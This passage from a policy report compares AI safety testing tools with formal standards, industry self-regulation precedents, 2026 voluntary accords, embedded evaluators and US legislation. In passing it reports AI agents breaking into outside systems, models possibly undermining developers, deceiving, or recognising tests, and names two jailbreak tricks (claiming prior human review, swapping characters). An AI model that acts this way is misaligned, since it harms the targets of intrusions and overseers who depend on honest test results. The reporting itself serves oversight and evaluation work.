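Both donations are still far from that point. A special interest group is developing CodeGuard, and the risk map is part of the coalition's shared tooling. The coalition mostly produces guidance, such as its November 2025 papers on signing AI models and responding to incidents (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*). In September 2026, CoSAI held a working session on a possible identity standard for AI agents.

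The coalition also covers only part of AI safety. CoSAI's charter includes stolen models, poisoned training data and prompt injection, but leaves out misinformation, hateful content and bias. This is a sensible boundary for security specialists, but even if all the coalition's work became ISO standards, an older applicant whom a hiring system had unfairly ranked lower would be no better protected.

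People in the industry often call something a "standard" well before any formal adoption. In August 2026, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations gave the Linux Foundation TRACE, a method for producing verifiable evidence of how AI agents run. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, describes it as a new open standard, although national bodies have not voted on it. TRACE could still become a de facto standard if enough companies adopt it.

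### The MLCommons hazard list

The list of harms that Llama Guard checks for has spread without any such procedure. It comes largely from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. MLCommons drew up its hazard categories for a safety benchmark, and Meta then trained Llama Guard on them. An early version of the benchmark, from April 2024, in turn used Llama Guard to mark models' responses, so the two were not independent checks on a model's safety.

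In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, a fuller benchmark with 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons kept half of the prompts secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. AILuminate also graded each system from "poor" to "excellent", which most testing tools don't do. For most grades, MLCommons compared the system with a reference made up of existing models. A system was "good" if it produced between half and one and a half times as many bad responses as the reference. A buyer can use the grade to see how a system compares with others, but if the reference is too dangerous for a hospital, a system graded "good" may be too.

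The list is probably the most influential of these examples, though it has the least formal standing. Every developer who installs Llama Guard with its default settings uses most of the list, usually without having heard of MLCommons. A national standards body that wanted to add a category such as unfair treatment of tenants would have to persuade a consortium in which it has no vote, or write its own list and hope that toolmakers adopt it.

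### Tools that governments build

Governments have also built testing tools, and companies use them. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework that gives a model test questions, lets it use software tools if the test requires them, and scores the results. Anthropic built its tool Petri on top of Inspect, and the institute now uses Petri in its own assessments, so in this case the public and private tools complement each other rather than compete.

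Dioptra, which NIST released publicly in 2024, is a testbed for measuring how much an attack reduces a model's performance. It records each experiment so that others can repeat it. NIST began with older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers, so Dioptra has more in common with Microsoft's Counterfit than with PyRIT.

Singapore has connected tools and standards more deliberately. Its AI Verify toolkit, which became open source in 2023, combines software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist on how a company manages its AI. A company can run the toolkit on its own computers and show customers the report. The government has published comparisons of AI Verify with NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can reuse much of its evidence across them. In 2024 Singapore added Moonshot, which tests language models with benchmarks and red teaming.

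The Singaporean government built AI Verify but lets users decide which results are acceptable, much as NVIDIA does with garak. The tool does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system that passes is safe. The government also involved companies, and the foundation that looks after AI Verify started with Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce among its leading members. Public ownership gives a regulator one practical advantage, since no company can withdraw the tool or start charging for its best tests. But the tool could still lose its funding after a change of government, much as a company's tool could after a change of business strategy.

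### Guidance between tool and standard

A growing body of written guidance, including NIST's current work on evaluation, sits between software and formal standards. It gives people a method to follow, but it is voluntary and no national bodies have voted on it. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre published a draft of good practice for automated benchmark tests of language models, with advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The later draft on measuring uplift covers a harder kind of test, which involves human participants. Such guidance could make it less likely that two testers count failures differently, but it does not set a maximum failure rate.

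NIST has also tried to shorten the formal process. In 2025 it began preparing "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then offers to private standards bodies as a starting point. One of the first topics was the testing and evaluation of AI systems. The standards bodies can change the text, but they skip some of the months a committee spends writing a first draft. The process also lets a public agency choose the starting point, a choice often made by whichever company sent the most experts.

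OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 20, 2026) is closer to the tools. It divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. garak mainly helps with exploitation, the phase in which testers try to make the system fail. Before that, the shop's engineers would have to find out which databases the assistant can reach. Afterwards, they would have to work out how much harm a leak could do and fix the cause. If they skipped the mapping phase, they could easily get a clean garak report without having tested an important database.

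The manual emphasises reproducible findings, which a formal standard would also need. A standards committee could adopt the manual's eight phases, and a customer could write them into a contract without waiting for the committee. Until one of these happens, a company can follow three of the phases and still call its work red teaming.

There are now so many documents that the organisations behind them have started to coordinate. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists itself, NIST, OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI among the founders of a group called MOSAIC. Rob van der Veer, who took part, said of its purpose, "Our job here is not to build another framework." Van der Veer is an executive at a software company, founded an open OWASP guide to AI security, and co-edits the European standard on security for the AI Act, so he can carry ideas between the different kinds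 of document. Someone in his position can bring practical experience to a committee that badly needs it, but the overlap also means that an open guide and a formal standard may reflect the judgement of the same few people.

### Who sits on the committees

The membership of the European AI committee gives reason to doubt that formal bodies are more independent than companies, which is the usual argument for preferring formal standards to company tools. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its membership as "largely drawn from industry". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the money or don't know that they can.

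The SPDX working group shows that opening meetings to everyone can achieve little by itself. 92 people attended at least one of 82 weekly online meetings, but only 20 attended more than six. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every week for three years, but the same commitment might take up much of one employee's time at a charity that helps rejected job applicants.

Defenders of the formal process reply that a headcount exaggerates the companies' power. The experts write the drafts, but national bodies vote on them. Since 2023, under EU law, only these national bodies can make decisions about standards the Commission requests, so a company cannot vote directly. ISO's definition of consensus also requires that there be no "sustained opposition" from any important interest on a substantial point. Microsoft can change how PyRIT defines failure without anyone's agreement. But if it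 wanted a formal standard to use a definition that suited its own products, Google's experts could object, the public could comment, and national bodies could demand an explanation.

This is a strong reply to the fear that one company will write the rules, but a weaker one to the fear that the industry as a whole will, because the companies may all prefer a standard without thresholds. A multinational can also send experts to the committees of several countries, so apparent agreement between national bodies may partly be agreement among colleagues. The EU pays for groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses to take part, but these groups can only comment and advise, while the national bodies vote.

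The coalition that received Google's and Cisco's gifts has weaker protections. Under OASIS's rules, each sponsor can appoint one voting member of the governing board, and the technical steering committee gets one seat. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) lists ten premier sponsors, all companies. According to CoSAI, the board's two chairs work for Google and Cisco, and the steering committee's two chairs work for IBM and Anthropic. But discussions and contributions must stay public, so outsiders can see who proposed what.

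The European committee's work has raised concerns about openness. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published by the European Ombudsman on November 27, 2026, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards organisations develop AI standards. She cannot compel the Commission to act. Outsiders can find it easier to follow changes to garak, whose code and revision history are public online, than the drafting of a standard that will help define their legal rights.

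The formal route has one safeguard that none of the tools has. A European standard brings the legal presumption only after the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, and the Commission can refuse if the text falls short of its request. The Commission is a public body that the European Parliament can question, and people can challenge its decision in court. It might hesitate to refuse after waiting more than three years for the text, particularly if that meant postponing the law again.

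## Whether voluntary use lasts without enforcement

Companies follow European standards partly because authorities can fine them for breaking the law that the standards support. Nobody can fine the online shop for skipping a garak scan. If the shop updates its assistant the week before Christmas, its engineers can put the scan off until January. Other work may seem more urgent by then, so the shop could stop testing without ever deciding to.

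### What a binding standard adds

A binding standard adds four things to a testing tool. A duty to run the test would keep the shop from putting it off. A pass mark would settle whether a 3% failure rate is good enough to launch. An outside check would make it harder for the shop to leave the courier probe out of its results. A penalty for failing, such as a fine or a sales ban, would give the shop a reason to delay the launch past the Christmas season if the assistant leaks addresses.

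A duty to run the scan, a pass mark and an outside check are each weak without the others. If the shop only had to run the scan, it could find that half the responses leak and launch anyway. If it also had to reach a pass mark but nobody outside checked its testing, it could keep choosing easier probes until it passed.

Companies do plenty of testing without any of the four. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT because it saves time, and the shop has its own reasons to avoid a scandal over customers' data. It is doubtful whether a company would keep running a test that costs more than it gains from the result. AI safety tools are too new to provide good long-run evidence, but two older industries have tried to regulate themselves, one without sanctions and the other with the backing of a regulator.

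### Chemical plants without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the next few years the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. Members had to promise to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. In the programme's first decade the association did not require outside audits. It could expel members for breaking the codes but did not.

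Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law made the facilities report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could weight each chemical by its toxicity and compare each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

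Companies that join a programme may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their emissions. To help separate the effect of membership from these differences, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) predicted which companies would join from the characteristics that other companies in the same industry had before the programme began. The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. One possible reason is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the plants. Critics of company-built AI tools fear a similar effect.

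The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year. This was a 69% reduction, which implies a fall from roughly 4.3 accidents to 1.3.

The two results are consistent if companies mostly keep the promises that also protect them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops its production, while the harm from steady emissions falls mainly on people who live nearby. By this reasoning, an employer would probably keep testing whether attackers can steal its data through an AI system, even without a requirement to do so. It would have less reason to keep testing whether the system ranks older job applicants unfairly, because the applicants bear most of that harm.

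### Nuclear plants under a regulator

The American nuclear industry's programme has a much better reputation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it announces them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the plants separately and can fine an operator or shut a reactor down.

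In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical nuclear plant in the early 1980s had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and ran at 63% of its capacity. By the late 2000s, he said, it usually had none and ran at more than 90%.

These figures are weaker evidence than the chemical studies. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania better shows how the two bodies worked together. INPO had criticised its management for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph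 Rees, who recounts this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concludes that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator in the background.

### Why the two programmes differed

INPO sent inspectors and was backed by a regulator that could act on serious failures. Responsible Care had neither in its early years. Nuclear operators also had an unusual stake in one another's safety, because there were only a few dozen of them and another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed all their plants. Most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

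The largest AI developers are like the nuclear operators in that there are few of them and an accident at one can bring restrictions on all. But they compete far more fiercely than electricity companies did, which makes them reluctant to share what they learn. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators placed inside one company from working at another at the same time. INPO's method, by contrast, relies on engineers who move between companies and take lessons with them.

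Businesses that merely use AI, like the shop, are closer to the chemical companies. There are thousands of them, and if one stops testing, the others are unlikely to notice. An outsider would also struggle to repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a law required both groups to report emissions in the same way, and nothing similar exists for AI failures.

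### Promises in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a well-known promise, in place since 2023, to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. Anthropic may be right, but the argument applies to any promise that would make a company lose its lead. The organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding standards could cite this argument as a reason not to rely on such promises.

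*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. A company that has dropped its promise to slow down can therefore still do so when it sees a reason to. But outsiders can no longer say in advance what would make Anthropic stop.

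The US government has relied on agreements too. In May, its AI testing centre, CAISI, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says these agreements cover every major American developer of advanced models, though Meta was not one of the five. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker guardrails so it could test what the underlying model could do.

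In tests with Anthropic, the centre found that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping some characters for others. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses. A company can easily agree to such tests because it learns about flaws in its own product at public expense. The arrangement is untested in cases where the centre wants a profitable model kept off the market, which it has no power to require.

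The day before CAISI's announcement, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was weighing a mandatory review before release. About a month later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instead set up voluntary reviews of new advanced models by federal agencies, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions.

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

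1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
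4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and banks have a similar one. The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

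The accord sets no minimum standard for a company's controls. An external auditor judges only whether they work as the company intended, and the company faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

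Public opinion may give the promises some force. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that openly abandoned the accord would risk losing customers and increasing support for stricter laws. One that hired a lenient auditor would risk much less, because few people would notice. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name any members or explain its powers.

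### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have acted most visibly on the accord's third layer. Anthropic had already been paying attention to outside reviews of its risk reports, the documents in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

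METR was not much more satisfied in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

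Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is to the company's credit, but if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, the public might never have heard of it.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access much like that of an employee. It also listed what evaluators need, including independence from the company, which rules out owning its shares. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how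 it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike bank regulators, however, METR cannot order the company to change its conduct.

In the first results, published on November 5, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves itself could outpace attempts to control it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and withholding the evidence may even be good for safety, but other researchers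 can't check METR's reasoning without it.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement. Even a very well-informed outside reviewer therefore can't substitute for a fixed standard that models must meet.

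OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

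Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it if the models did so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Free software cannot replace this useful work, because only someone with access can find out whether a company's private tests are any good.

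Researchers outside the company objected to the limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could discourage employees with bad news from coming forward. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet.

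*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, which are also mixed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are simply unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, is glad that OpenAI chose good organisations when it didn't have to choose any, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

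All of this happened within about three months of the worst publicity the industry had ever had, so it shows how companies act under pressure and doesn't yet tell us whether they will do the same once the pressure eases. The agreements are short-term, and OpenAI could let all four lapse in 2027 without breaking a law.

### Laws that hold companies to their own plans

California has tried to make promises like these harder to drop. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation,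 and the law protects employees who report dangers.

The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A developer can use Petri or its own private tests and set its own threshold for stopping. It can also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It would have the smaller but still useful effect of stopping a company from quietly ignoring a promise that remained in its published framework.

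New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, but some members of Congress want a single federal law instead. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the September letter, objected that the draft would turn the present minimum for state laws into a maximum.

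The draft's largest fine, $1 million a day, would total $365 million over a year, or 73% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. It would matter much less to Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus in September described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers with a federal licence. The licence matters because the government could revoke it if a verifier approved everything, whereas under the accord a lenient auditor might win more customers.

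Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October that comes closest to setting a pass mark for AI models. NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. The plan is not yet a bill and leaves the penalties for later (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Earlier in the year, Cantwell co-sponsored a milder bill under which NIST's AI centre would develop voluntary testing standards. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, has spoken of a role for "independent judges", and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, has been working on his own bill.

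Anthropic drafted its own version of the FRONTIER Act, and the draft leaked. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, some of its provisions were tougher than the original's and others were milder. He doubted that the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3 will have to start again in the next Congress.

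The table shows which of the four elements each arrangement has. The last two rows are proposals.

| Arrangement | Duty to test | Pass mark | Outside check | Consequence for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free tool by itself | No | No | No | No |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Promise to follow codes | No | No | Expulsion, never used |
| INPO with the NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poor grade, higher premiums, fines or closure |
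| CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Yes, if the company agrees | No |
| White House accord | Promise | No | Yes, by an auditor the company picks | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | By agreement | No | Yes, within agreed limits | Bad publicity |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, under the company's own framework | Set by the company | Attorney general, but no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
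| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Minimum requirements for frameworks | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day in the June draft |
| Cantwell's plan | Yes | NIST standards | Government and independent testers | Not yet decided |

### The case against mandates

A cell in the table may be empty because there is no settled way to measure what belongs there. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, worries that talk of audits puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on various tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. If lawmakers chose a pass mark now, they might require every developer to meet a number that is a poor measure of the danger. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence first, because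 nobody can develop a standard from judgements they can't inspect.

Her objection is strongest for rare catastrophes. For ordinary failures, such as an assistant giving a customer's address to strangers, testers can agree on what counts as a leak and count how often it happens, so a pass mark would be much easier to defend. Most of the American proposals, however, focus on catastrophes.

Rules can also go out of date. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A model below the threshold in 2028 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2026. Dean Ball made a similar criticism of earlier thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting officials adjust the threshold without a new law. But agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing a rule,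 which may take longer than developing a new generation of models.

Compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an outside audit cost $500,000, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. A rule that applied to both could leave the market to the largest developers, so they may not mind it much. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting smaller firms. As a result, a small developer with a dangerous model has few duties under these laws, and the shop has none.

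A pass mark also gives companies a reason to work on the test rather than on safety, as happened with European cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official laboratory tests in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015. Carmakers achieved much of this gap legally, by preparing cars carefully for the laboratory. Volkswagen went further and installed software that recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anybody writing such software.

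The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence for voluntary testing than it might seem. The mandate gave the company a reason to cheat, but it also made the cheating illegal, and Volkswagen paid more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and settlements. If the company had only promised to keep emissions low, researchers could still have found higher emissions on the road, but the authorities would have had much less to punish.

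Penalties can also make companies less willing to look for problems. Anthropic chose to review its past test runs, found that its models had broken into real systems, and published the result. If every such incident had brought a large fine, the next company might review fewer runs. INPO keeps its grades confidential partly so that plant staff will speak openly to its inspectors. A law can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the failure. SB 53 leans that way, since developers meet their reporting duty if they report an incident on time and break the law if they hide it.
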